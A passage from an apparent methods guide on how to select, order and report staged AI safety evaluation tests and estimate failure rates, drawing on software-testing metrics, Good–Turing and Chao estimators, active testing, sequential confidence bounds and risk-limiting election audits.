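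The first figure matters more for a decision about safety, because it shows how much of the list remains untested. An evaluator with a poor pool of tests can reach 100% of the best possible value and still cover very little. The second figure helps explain a shortfall. If coverage is low but close to the best possible, the evaluator needs a larger budget or better tests. If it is well below the best possible, earlier choices are part of the reason. When the best set is too hard to find, the evaluator can use the upper limit from the section on test orders to calculate a minimum for the second figure and report, for example, "at least 83%".

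### Local losses behind a higher total

Re-optimising can raise total coverage but lower the coverage of a particular item. Suppose an evaluator tested the first version of a system at the midpoint of the road, and can run only two tests on the next version. The table shows how similar each point is to its nearest test.

| Point | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version: test at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
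| Re-optimised: tests at 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 4.25 |
| Extended: tests at 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 4 |

Re-optimising raises the total from 3.5 to 4.25, but the evaluator no longer tests the midpoint and has to infer its result from its neighbours. This matters a lot if the first version failed there. The cruder rule, which counts any point within 0.25 of a test as covered, does not show this loss, because coverage rises from 3 of 5 to 5 of 5 and the midpoint counts both times.

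Extending the test set never causes this kind of loss, because every item keeps the best proxy it already had. Re-optimising doesn't cause it either if the system has not changed, because the old results still apply. After re-optimising for a new version, the evaluator should list every item whose similarity to its nearest test has fallen, and mark those that failed before.

### Systems tested at different budgets

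Suppose one team tests system X with A, the best single test, and another tests system Y with B and C, the best pair. Coverage is 67% for X and 100% for Y, but the difference comes from the budgets, not the systems. If both systems fail only on behaviour 3, which A does not cover, only the second team finds a failure, and Y looks worse because it was tested more thoroughly.

Equal coverage would not make the comparison fair, because the behaviours covered can differ. A and B together cover five behaviours but miss behaviour 6, while A and C also cover five but miss behaviour 3.

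As with two versions of one system, a common core of tests partly solves the problem. If the second team also runs A, the two teams can compare results on that test. Reaching the same behaviours isn't enough, because B and C together reach all four of A's but may provoke them more or less strongly than A does. The teams should use their other tests only to describe each system separately.

One exemption in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models, depends on this kind of comparison. A developer doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. A developer who chooses new benchmarks for the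 new model would have to run them on the reference model too.

### Coverage at every budget

The final figure also doesn't show how coverage grew as tests were added. The orders A, B, C and B, C, A both cover all six behaviours by the third test, but someone planning to repeat the evaluation with fewer tests needs the whole curve to see that the first two tests in the second order would be enough.

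The coverage curve is more useful when shown next to the best possible coverage for each budget. In the example with twelve behaviours, a set of three tests can cover everything, but in the greedy order each test after the second adds only one behaviour. From the greedy curve alone, a reader might conclude that covering each remaining behaviour requires another test.

An evaluator testing in stages could not have followed that best curve with three runs, because the curve's sets are A, then A and E, then B, C and D, which together contain five different tests. The horizontal axis should therefore show the total number of runs, with a mark wherever the evaluator changed the set. The curve continues past each mark if the system stays the same, but if a new version makes the old results void after the second test, that version's curve starts again from zero.

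### How software testers judge an order

In software testing, *test-suite minimisation* looks for the smallest set of tests that still covers everything the full suite covers. For the six behaviours, that set is B and C, so A is redundant even though it is the best test to run first. *Test-case prioritisation* instead keeps every test and ranks them. *Empirically Evaluating the Use of Bytecode for Diversity-Based Test Case Prioritisation* (2025) defines the aim of prioritisation as getting the greatest benefit if a limited budget stops testing early, at an arbitrary point.

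Testers usually judge such an order by its *average percentage of faults detected*, or APFD, a measure that Rothermel, Elbaum and their colleagues developed around 2000. For n tests and m faults, let TF_i be the position of the first test that detects fault i. Then

$$\mathrm{APFD} = 1 - \frac{TF_1 + TF_2 + \cdots + TF_m}{nm} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

If the six behaviours are treated as faults, the order A, B, C detects four at position 1, one more at position 2 and the last at position 3. The six faults' positions add up to 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, so APFD is 1 − 9/18 + 1/6, or about 0.67. This is the area under the coverage curve when both axes run from 0 to 1 and straight lines join the points. The order B, A, C has a sum of 10 and a lower APFD of about 0.61.

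The order B, C, A also has a sum of 9, so it has the same APFD as A, B, C, although their curves differ. When the full suite detects every fault, APFD equals the average coverage over all n budgets minus 1/(2n), so it gives every budget the same weight. A, B, C covers one more behaviour than B, C, A at a budget of one and one fewer at a budget of two, so the differences cancel. An evaluator who expects testing to reach the second budget should prefer B, C, A, but can only see this from the curves, since the two APFD values are equal.

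The measure also assumes that all tests take the same amount of time or other resources. *How Do Static and Dynamic Test Case Prioritization Techniques Perform* (2018) describes a version called APFDc, which accounts for the resources each test uses and the severity of each fault. Suppose A takes three hours, B and C take one hour each, and all the faults are equally severe. The order A, B, C then scores 0.53, and B, C, A scores 0.80 because B and C find all the faults in the first two hours.

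If the money runs out before the end of the order, plain APFD is no longer suitable. *Test Case Selection and Prioritization Using Machine Learning* (2021) describes a normalised version for this case, which uses the share of all faults that the completed tests detect, p:

$$\mathrm{NAPFD} = p - \frac{TF_1 + TF_2 + \cdots + TF_m}{nm} + \frac{p}{2n}$$

Here n is the number of tests the evaluator ran, and TF_i is 0 for a fault that none of them detects. With two tests, A then B scores 0.54, while B then C scores 0.50 even though B and C together find all six faults. The formula measures the area under the shortened curve, where the last point has half the weight of the one before it. This is harmless when every order ends at the same point, as with the full suite. When the sets differ, the formula can rank the worse final set first, so an evaluator should also report the final coverage.

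All these measures count only known faults. An order can score well on them and still miss a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

### Behaviours on nobody's list

Ecologists face this problem when they sample insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied ecologists' methods to *fuzzing*, which looks for faults in software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an insect, and each kind of behaviour to a species.

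The central tool is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If n random inputs include f₁ kinds of behaviour that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next input will show a new kind is roughly

$$U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

This is because a result would have been a discovery, had it come last, exactly when no other result was of its kind. That holds for the f₁ results whose kind occurred once, which make up a share f₁/n of all results. Since the inputs are random, each result was equally likely to come last, so this share is a fair estimate of how often a new input produces a new kind of result.

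Suppose an evaluator runs 200 prompts drawn at random from users' requests and sorts the responses into 30 kinds of behaviour, 12 of which occur only once. The estimated chance that the next prompt will produce a new kind is 12/200, or 6%. An estimated 94% of similar prompts would therefore produce a kind already seen, and Böhme calls this share the *sample coverage*.

A report that says "94% coverage" should make clear that this is a percentage of prompts, not of kinds. The missing 6% could be one fairly common kind or hundreds of rare ones. A widely used estimate by Anne Chao puts the number of unseen kinds at about f₁²/(2f₂) or more, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. In the example this is 144/8 = 18, so there are probably at least 48 kinds, of which the evaluator has seen at most about 63%.

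The same counts help to decide whether another stage is worth paying for. Let S(n) be the number of kinds seen so far and f₀ the estimated number unseen. The expected number after m more random inputs is

$$S(n+m) = S(n) + f_0\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{f_1}{n f_0 + f_1}\right)^{m}\right]$$

The formula predicts that 200 more prompts would reveal about nine new kinds, compared with 30 from the first 200. The evaluator can weigh that against the cost, but the prediction becomes less reliable the further it extends beyond the original sample.

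Böhme tested estimates of this kind on six open-source programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. The study was preliminary, and how far to trust such estimates is still an open question. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to check estimates of the most coverage a fuzzer could reach.

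### Why chosen tests need a separate random sample

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that each input was equally likely to have come last. Deliberate selection breaks this assumption, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

An evaluator who avoids overlap between tests makes almost every behaviour look rare. B and C reach six behaviours, each exactly once. When one test can show several kinds of behaviour, f₁/n estimates the average number of new kinds a further test would show, which is 6/2 = 3 here. But the only test left in the pool is A, which adds none. An evaluator who keeps returning to known failures has the opposite problem, because few kinds are seen exactly once. If 50 variations on one successful attack all produce the same failure, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, even if other kinds of failure are common elsewhere.

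The fuzzer in Böhme's study also favoured inputs similar to those that had already led to something new, and the estimates still worked fairly well. This offers some reassurance for automated searches with very large numbers of inputs, but probably little for a few dozen tests that an evaluator chose because they differ from one another.

The solution is to reserve part of each stage's budget for random prompts from a stated source, and to calculate the estimate from those alone. The random sample can grow from stage to stage without any loss from nesting. The chosen tests can still count towards the result, as long as the evaluator chose them without looking at the random results. If they had also found seven of the 12 kinds that occurred once in the random sample, only five of the 200 random results would have been new to the evaluator, and the estimated chance of a new kind would fall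 from 6% to 2.5%.

The estimate applies only to prompts from the same source, so a sample of ordinary requests reveals little about what a determined attacker would find. It also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts behaviours into kinds, because splitting one kind into several usually creates more kinds that occur only once. The evaluator should choose the sorting rule before seeing the results and keep it the same across stages.

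### What reporting standards require

Recent standards require evaluators to report some of what a reader needs, mostly how they selected tests rather than how the selection changed. The most specific requirement is in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report must state how many items the developer ran. If these were part of a longer test, full credit also requires stating the size of the original test and how the items were chosen, such as at random or by particular criteria. McCaslin and colleagues explain that this choice affects what the results mean. For example, unusually difficult items could set too high a standard for the model, while a narrower selection might match the threat better.

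None of the standard's 28 criteria covers tests added or dropped between stages. A developer could get full credit on the relevant criterion by stating the final number of items and selection rule, yet leave out an earlier set of tests that gave different results.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) addresses that gap more directly. Its reporting items include whether the evaluator ran the evaluation on earlier versions without reporting the results, the timeline from running the tests to releasing the results, and how they handled the risk of selective reporting. An evaluator who re-optimised between stages could use the timeline to show which results were available when the set changed.

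The European code requires developers who sign it to give the EU's AI Office all results of evaluations relevant to understanding the most serious risks, along with descriptions of the tests and comparisons of scores across model versions. They must also supply at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An outsider can use these samples to judge what the tests are like, but not what a different selection would have covered. When developers update a report, they must include a version number, a date and a list of changes with reasons. That list is a natural place to record tests added and dropped, although the code's rules on documentation and updates don't specifically cover test selection.

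Newer guidance for third-party evaluators comes from *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It treats the choice of items as part of the evaluation protocol and recommends recording each change to the protocol, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It also recommends numbering versions of an evaluation, with a new major version for a significant change in design and a new minor version for an addition. An extended test set would therefore usually be a minor version, and a re-optimised set a major one.

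Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model, and the guidance also recommends doing this on different items from those used for the final score. An evaluator who used the first-stage tests for such adjustments should therefore leave them out of both the reported results and the coverage figure. The guidance does not cover red-teaming, and it does not settle whether versions of an evaluation that need less computing power count as good practice.

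### A model disclosure

The table shows how an evaluator might report a two-stage evaluation of the twelve behaviours. The system changed between the stages, and the evaluator re-optimised the set of tests but kept one from the first stage as a common core.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Version 1 in stage 1, version 2 in stage 2 |
| Pool | Five scenarios, A to E; closed before stage 1 |
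| List and counting rule | Twelve behaviours; a test covers a behaviour if it has produced it in at least one earlier system |
| Objective | Number of behaviours covered, with equal weights |
| Budget | Two tests in stage 1, four in stage 2 |
| Selection rule | Stage 1: the best pair. Stage 2: the best set of four that keeps exactly one stage 1 test; ties go to the test that covers more behaviours |
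| Date of the rule | Before stage 1 |
| Tests added and dropped | Added B, C and D; kept A; dropped E |
| Final coverage | Stage 1: 9 of 12. Stage 2: 12 of 12. Both are the best possible for the budget |
| Curve for version 1 (A, E) | 5, 9 |
| Curve for version 2 (A, D, B, C) | 5, 8, 10, 12 |
| Best possible for one to four tests | 5, 9, 12, 12 |
| Behaviours with a different test | b3, c3, d2 and d3, which E reached in stage 1 and B, C or D reached in stage 2 |
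| Basis for comparing versions | Test A only, which reaches five behaviours |
| Unlisted behaviours | 200 random user prompts on version 2; about 6% of similar prompts would show a kind not in this sample |
| Other runs | None |

The reader can see that the rise from 9 to 12 behaviours came from the larger budget, and that the evaluator can compare the two versions directly on only five behaviours. The list of behaviours with a different test also shows which changes in results need careful interpretation. If version 1 failed on b3 under test E and version 2 passes under test B, the developer may have fixed the problem, or B may be easier. The evaluator could have avoided that doubt by keeping E instead of A, because E, B, C and D also cover all twelve behaviours. A good selection rule might therefore prioritize keeping tests that the earlier version failed.

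If an evaluator can't publish the tests because developers could train on them or because they contain dangerous information, the disclosure can use labels such as A and B, as this one does. To prove later that the pool and the rule did not change, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the full document before testing starts. A hash is a short code that anyone with the document can recompute, and even a small edit would change it. *Evaluation Cards* suggests publishing hashes of plans that are kept private. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and including that body's statement in the report.

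## Estimating failure rates from tests chosen in stages

When a system fails 10 of 100 tests, 10% is a fair estimate of its failure rate in use only if the tests are a random sample of what people use it for. If an evaluator chose the tests to cover many behaviours or to provoke failures, the share the system fails also depends on that choice. The evaluator can correct for this by weighting the results, or run a random sample alongside the chosen tests.

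### Why chosen tests give the wrong rate

Suppose refund disputes make up 5% of the conversations that a customer-service system handles. An evaluator expects trouble there, and so draws 50 tests at random from disputes and 50 from all other conversations. Ten of the disputes fail and nothing else does. Each category should count in proportion to its share of use:

$$0.05 \times \frac{10}{50} + 0.95 \times \frac{0}{50} = 0.01$$

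The system failed 10% of the tests, but it fails in an estimated 1% of use.

This estimate is less certain than it looks, because the system could still fail outside disputes even though all 50 tests there passed. If it failed there 5.8% of the time, 50 random tests would still all pass about one time in twenty, and the overall failure rate would be 6.5%. The usual formula understates this uncertainty, giving a margin of error of only about 0.6 percentage points, because it treats a category with no observed failures as having no variation. An evaluator who mainly wanted the overall rate should have run more tests outside disputes.

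Choosing tests for coverage distorts the estimated failure rate less predictably. A coverage set may contain one test for a situation that arises every minute and one for a situation that arises once a year. Such a set overstates the failure rate if the failures are mostly in rare situations, and understates it if they are mostly in common ones.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

The calculation for refund disputes is a simple case of weighting by selection probability. Let N be the number of tests in a pool that represents use, and π_i the chance that test i ends up in the sample. Each failure then counts 1/π_i times:

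$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{failed } i} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

If the pool has 1,000 conversations, 50 of them disputes, the evaluator has run every dispute and one in 19 of the other 950. Each failed dispute counts once, so the ten failures give an estimated failure rate of 10 in 1,000, or 1%. A failure outside disputes would have counted 19 times, because each of those conversations had only a 1 in 19 chance of being selected. One such failure would have raised the estimate to 2.9%.

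This works only if every test in the pool has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Greedy selection does not meet this condition because the tests it leaves out had no chance of being selected. The driving studies described earlier weighted each chosen scenario by the share of traffic that resembled it. This method does not require random selection, but its accuracy depends on the assumption that similar scenarios have similar results.

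### Active testing

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to favour likely failures without distorting the estimate. It is intended for cases where running a model takes much less effort than checking its answers. A second model, the *surrogate*, predicts how badly the tested model will do on each item. The evaluator draws items at random, giving higher probabilities to those with worse predicted results, and may update the surrogate after each draw.

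A plain average of these results would overstate the error. The correction, which comes from earlier work by Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, multiplies the mth result by

$$v_m = \frac{(N-M)\,u_m + (M-m)}{N-m}$$

before averaging. Here N is again the size of the pool, and M is the total number of tests run. The ratio u_m is the chance of picking the mth test in a uniform draw from those still available, divided by the chance that the evaluator actually gave it. When the pool is much larger than the sample, a test that was three times as likely to come up as in a uniform draw counts for about a third, and one that was half as likely counts about double. If the evaluator runs the whole pool, every weight is 1. Because M appears in the formula, an evaluator who extends the sample should recalculate the weights of the earlier tests too.

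Good predictions can make the estimate very precise. Suppose 10 prompts in a pool of 1,000 would fail, and the evaluator knew which ones and drew only from those, each with probability 1/10. The first draw would be a failure with a weight of 1/100, so that single test would give an estimate of exactly 1%. Real predictions are less accurate, and a bad one can badly distort the estimate. If a prompt had only a twentieth of the uniform probability and then failed, it would count as about 20 failures. To limit this, Kossen and colleagues gave every item a minimum probability. On image-classification tasks, their method needed only about a quarter to a half as many checked answers as uniform sampling for the same precision.

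The selection probabilities may depend on earlier results, so the method suits testing in stages. It could also be used to estimate a failure rate from an adaptive search, if testers record the probability of every choice and make some choices uniformly at random. If the search always runs the most promising test, the other tests have no chance of being selected, and weighting the results afterwards cannot correct for that.

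For language models, the original method took a lot of computation because it retrained the surrogate repeatedly and ran the tested model on the whole pool before choosing which answers to check. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used a surrogate that sees a few labelled examples in its prompt, then stays fixed, and can be much smaller than the tested model. On text-classification tasks, this typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with uniform sampling. Choosing tests by the surrogate's own uncertainty, without first running the tested model, also worked well, which matters to an evaluator who pays for every run. With a fixed surrogate, the evaluator can draw the whole test order in advance and stop at any planned budget, so the samples are nested.

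In one case the method did badly because of wrong labels. The surrogate favoured items with surprising answers, and many of those answers were labelling mistakes. Of the 45 items on which the tested model had the largest errors, 75% had the wrong label. An unreliable automated judge could cause the same problem in red-teaming. Berrada and colleagues also give an estimate of the method's error that needs only a single run and can serve as a warning sign. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time.

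### What a clean sample proves

Evaluators often find no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out how much evidence such a result provides.

Suppose a system fails either 1% of the time or 0.5% of the time, and the evaluator wants to know which. The chance that n independent tests all pass is 0.99ⁿ at the higher rate and 0.995ⁿ at the lower one. By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by the ratio of these chances, (0.99/0.995)ⁿ, so each clean test reduces the odds by about half a percent. In general, let p be the higher rate, rp the lower one, and τ the factor to which the evaluator wants to reduce the odds. Setting the ratio equal to τ and solving for n gives

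$$n = \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p\,(1-r)}$$

Halving the odds takes 138 clean tests, and cutting them tenfold takes 458. A simpler standard uses only the higher rate and limits the chance that a system with that rate would pass by luck, which Kaur calls false certification. For a system that fails 1% of the time, requiring 299 clean tests keeps this chance below 5%, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

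The required numbers grow in inverse proportion to the failure rate. In Kaur's table, the lower rate is always half the higher one.

| Clean tests needed to | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
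| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad each error would be. If releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two failure rates are equally likely before testing, the evaluator should cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 100 before release.

Kaur assumes that no one could run more than 100,000 roughly independent tests, and concludes that no feasible benchmark can certify safety at failure rates near 1 in 100,000. That limit is a judgement about cost, and cheap automated prompts may raise it, since Yao and colleagues ran about 1.1 million model-and-prompt pairs. Checking the results would still be hard. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100,000, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would report ten false failures for every real one.

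For rare harms, skilled attacks can provide evidence that random prompts cannot. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of safe systems, its failure reduces those odds by only a third. The evaluator therefore needs to try the campaign on reference systems to know how much evidence a failure provides. Even if an expert writes a hundred prompts during the campaign, it counts as one trial, because each prompt responds to the last answer.

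### Similar tests and diverse tests

The formula assumes that tests are roughly independent draws at the same failure rate. Benchmarks often contain families of prompts from one template, which tend to pass or fail together. In the extreme case, 300 prompts in 30 families of ten amount to 30 trials, and a system that fails on 1% of families would pass them all 74% of the time. For partial overlap, Kaur uses a standard correction from survey sampling, which divides the number of tests by

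$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where m is the family size and ρ the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 299 tests are worth about 157. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation for clean results, although similarity always makes a lucky pass more likely.

Choosing tests to be unlike one another removes this problem, but the formula still does not apply because the tests are not drawn at random from ordinary use. A diverse set can be better than a random one. If one of ten equally common categories always fails, ten random tests miss it 35% of the time, while a set with one test in each category always finds it. A diverse set can also be much worse. Suppose one of 100 categories makes up half of all use and fails 2% of the time, and the others never fail, so the overall failure rate is 1%. A diverse set with three tests in each category would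 find no failures 94% of the time, compared with 5% for 300 random tests.

Published safety benchmarks differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared two, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. The queries were mostly ordinary requests, so the benchmarks may still represent deliberate attacks well. Unless the tests represent the situations of interest in some way, finding no failures in the tests puts no upper limit on the failure rate in those situations.

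### Looking at the results after each stage

An evaluator whose budget arrives in stages will want to check the results after each stage and stop if they are good enough. Each check gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck. The table shows how many random tests it takes to certify that a failure rate is below 1%, with a 5% risk of error.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed if this is the only look | Tests needed if all three looks are planned |
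|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 380 |
| 1 | 473 | 550 |
| 2 | 628 | 710 |

A system that fails 1% of the time meets each rule in the middle column just under 5% of the time, so each rule is sound on its own. But an evaluator who tries the three rules in turn and stops once the system meets one would certify that system 9.3% of the time.

*Group-sequential plans*, which medical researchers use in clinical trials, avoid this by fixing the looks in advance and setting a stricter standard at each. The right-hand column shows such a plan, with a total risk of error of 4.8%. Looking up to three times therefore requires about 80 extra tests at each look.

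Such a plan is valid only if the evaluator keeps to the schedule, which may be impossible when someone else controls the budget. A *confidence sequence* removes this restriction by providing an interval after every test, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at a sample size fixed in advance, but *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) explains that this guarantee can fail when the results influence the decision to stop.

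An evaluator can build a confidence sequence by imagining a series of bets. To test whether the failure rate is 1%, the evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets that failures are rarer, at odds that would be fair if the rate were 1%. In a fair game, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. If the total reaches 20, the evaluator can reject the 1% rate with at most a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting it.

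Kaur's two rates provide suitable bets. A clean test multiplies the stake by 0.995/0.99, and a failure halves it (0.005/0.01). Without failures, the stake reaches 20 after 595 tests. Each failure adds about 138 tests, enough to double the stake again. The 299-test rule is a bolder bet that multiplies the stake by 1/0.99 after each clean test but loses everything at the first failure. Without failures, the cautious bet needs about twice as many tests, but the evaluator can look at the results after every test, and the stake can recover from any failure. The evaluator obtains the confidence sequence by repeating the game for every possible failure rate and keeping the rates not yet rejected.

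Hsu and Shekhar use confidence sequences while actively choosing questions based on how earlier models answered them. In their experiments, uniform sampling sometimes did better than the adaptive rules. The intervals narrow more slowly when predictions are wrong or when some selection probabilities are very small. In the second case, a result with a huge weight could appear at any time, so the bets must stay small.

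Some tools use a Bayesian stopping rule instead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes one from the UK AI Security Institute that stops when the range of plausible scores, by default a 97% probability range, is narrow enough. In nine trial evaluations, each with about 200 items run ten times, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. Its scores differed from the full evaluation's by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tool requires tests in random order, and its stopping rule becomes more conservative when the measured rate falls below 1%, where an early stop could miss a rare event. The trials used a target width of five percentage points, which is narrow enough for many capability scores but too wide to separate a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. A Bayesian range also depends on prior assumptions and does not by itself limit how often the evaluator will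 stop with a wrong conclusion.

### How election audits extend a sample

Some election officials use random samples that grow in rounds. In a *risk-limiting audit*, as the Carter Center describes it, auditors examine a random sample of paper ballots and stop if the evidence for the reported outcome is strong enough. Otherwise they examine more ballots, up to a full hand count if necessary. If the reported outcome is wrong, the chance that the audit confirms it is at most a stated risk limit, such as 10%.

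Texas began its first statewide audit of this kind in November 2026, as Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to generate the random selection. Unless a random sample includes much of the population, its precision depends on its size and hardly at all on the fraction it covers. Some critics still demanded a full hand count because the audit looks at only a fraction of the votes. When testing prompts, a random sample of 300 estimates the failure rate in a pool of ten million about as precisely as in a pool of ten thousand.

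BRAVO, a widely used election audit method, works like the betting game. If the reported winner has 56% of the vote in a two-candidate race, each sampled ballot for the winner multiplies the evidence by 0.56/0.5 = 1.12, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.44/0.5 = 0.88. In a tied election these factors would average 1, so the game would be fair. With a risk limit of 10%, the audit stops when the product reaches 10. If the reported shares are correct, the audit takes a little over 300 ballots on average.

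Close races need far more ballots. *PROVIDENCE* (Broadrick, Vora and Zagórski, 2022) gives an example with a margin of one percentage point and a risk limit of 10%. A first round of 17,272 ballots has a 90% chance of confirming a correct outcome, and does so if at least 8,725 are for the winner. If the winner has 8,724, the auditors need a total of 34,078 ballots for another 90% chance. If the winner has 8,637, barely more than half, they need a total of 58,007. The first-round ballots stay in the tally in both cases.

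An earlier method, MINERVA, required auditors to fix the round sizes beforehand. In this example they would have gone to 43,180 ballots either way, which is too many after the near miss and too few after the poor result. Broadrick and colleagues prove that their method stays within the risk limit even if someone chooses the size of the next round after seeing the earlier ballots. The method multiplies the evidence from all earlier rounds by the evidence from the new one. The Rhode Island Board of Elections used it to audit a 2021 election. An evaluator whose second budget depends on the first results also needs a method whose guarantee holds when earlier results influence the next sample size.

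Auditors weigh the number of ballots against the number of rounds, because each round requires counties to coordinate and someone to find and unseal the boxes. A small first round is also more likely to show the losing candidate ahead by chance, which could cause public alarm. Similarly, each stage of an evaluation may require a new test environment, and a small random sample can make a good system look bad.

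The comparison with election audits is limited because a developer may update the system between rounds, while ballots stay the same. An audit also has a definite end. If the sample never confirms the reported outcome, the auditors eventually inspect every ballot and learn the true one (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021, *RiLACS*). An evaluator can similarly find the exact failure rate for a fixed pool of prompts by running them all, if each gives the same result every time, but no one can run every future conversation.

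### Splitting one budget

An evaluator who wants both a list of weaknesses and a failure rate can divide the budget between a coverage set and a random sample. The random sample is easier to plan, because its size depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make about the rate. If 50 random tests produce no failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5.8%. With no failures in 100 tests, this limit falls to 3.0%, in 200 to 1.5%, and in 400 to 0.7%. Both parts have diminishing returns, so it rarely makes sense to spend the whole budget on one.

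The three-stage plan below uses the schedule from the earlier table. It has 100 tests for coverage and up to 710 for estimating the failure rate.

| Stage | Coverage tests added | Random tests added | Total random tests | Certify a rate below 1% if total random failures are at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 380 | 380 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 170 | 550 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 160 | 710 | 2 |

A system that fails once in 1,000 uses would meet the standard 68% of the time at the first stage, and 97% of the time by the third. One that fails once in 200 uses would meet it only 37% of the time, even though its failure rate is half the limit. An evaluator who wants to certify systems that close to the limit needs a larger random sample.

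A team that can run only 100 tests could still detect a common failure with 50 random ones, since a system that fails 10% of the time would pass all 50 only 0.5% of the time. The team could choose the other 50 for coverage. If the main concern is a rare and severe harm, most of the budget should go to targeted tests, because a random sample within the budget is unlikely to find it.

The coverage tests can contribute to the estimated rate if they come from the same pool as the random sample. Suppose the pool contains 10,000 prompts from ordinary use. The evaluator chooses 100 for coverage, of which 8 fail, and then draws 300 at random from the remaining 9,900, of which 3 fail. The coverage tests represent only themselves, and each random test represents 33 prompts:

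$$\frac{8 + 33 \times 3}{10{,}000} = 1.07\%$$

Simply combining the results would give 11 failures in 400 tests, or 2.75%. The calculation should exclude specially written tests that are not in the pool. The evaluator can list their failures separately.

When the developer fixes problems between stages, the evaluator should rerun the coverage tests that failed, to see whether the fixes worked, but should draw new prompts for the new version's random sample. If the developer has seen the earlier random failures, the new version may pass those prompts without having improved on others like them.
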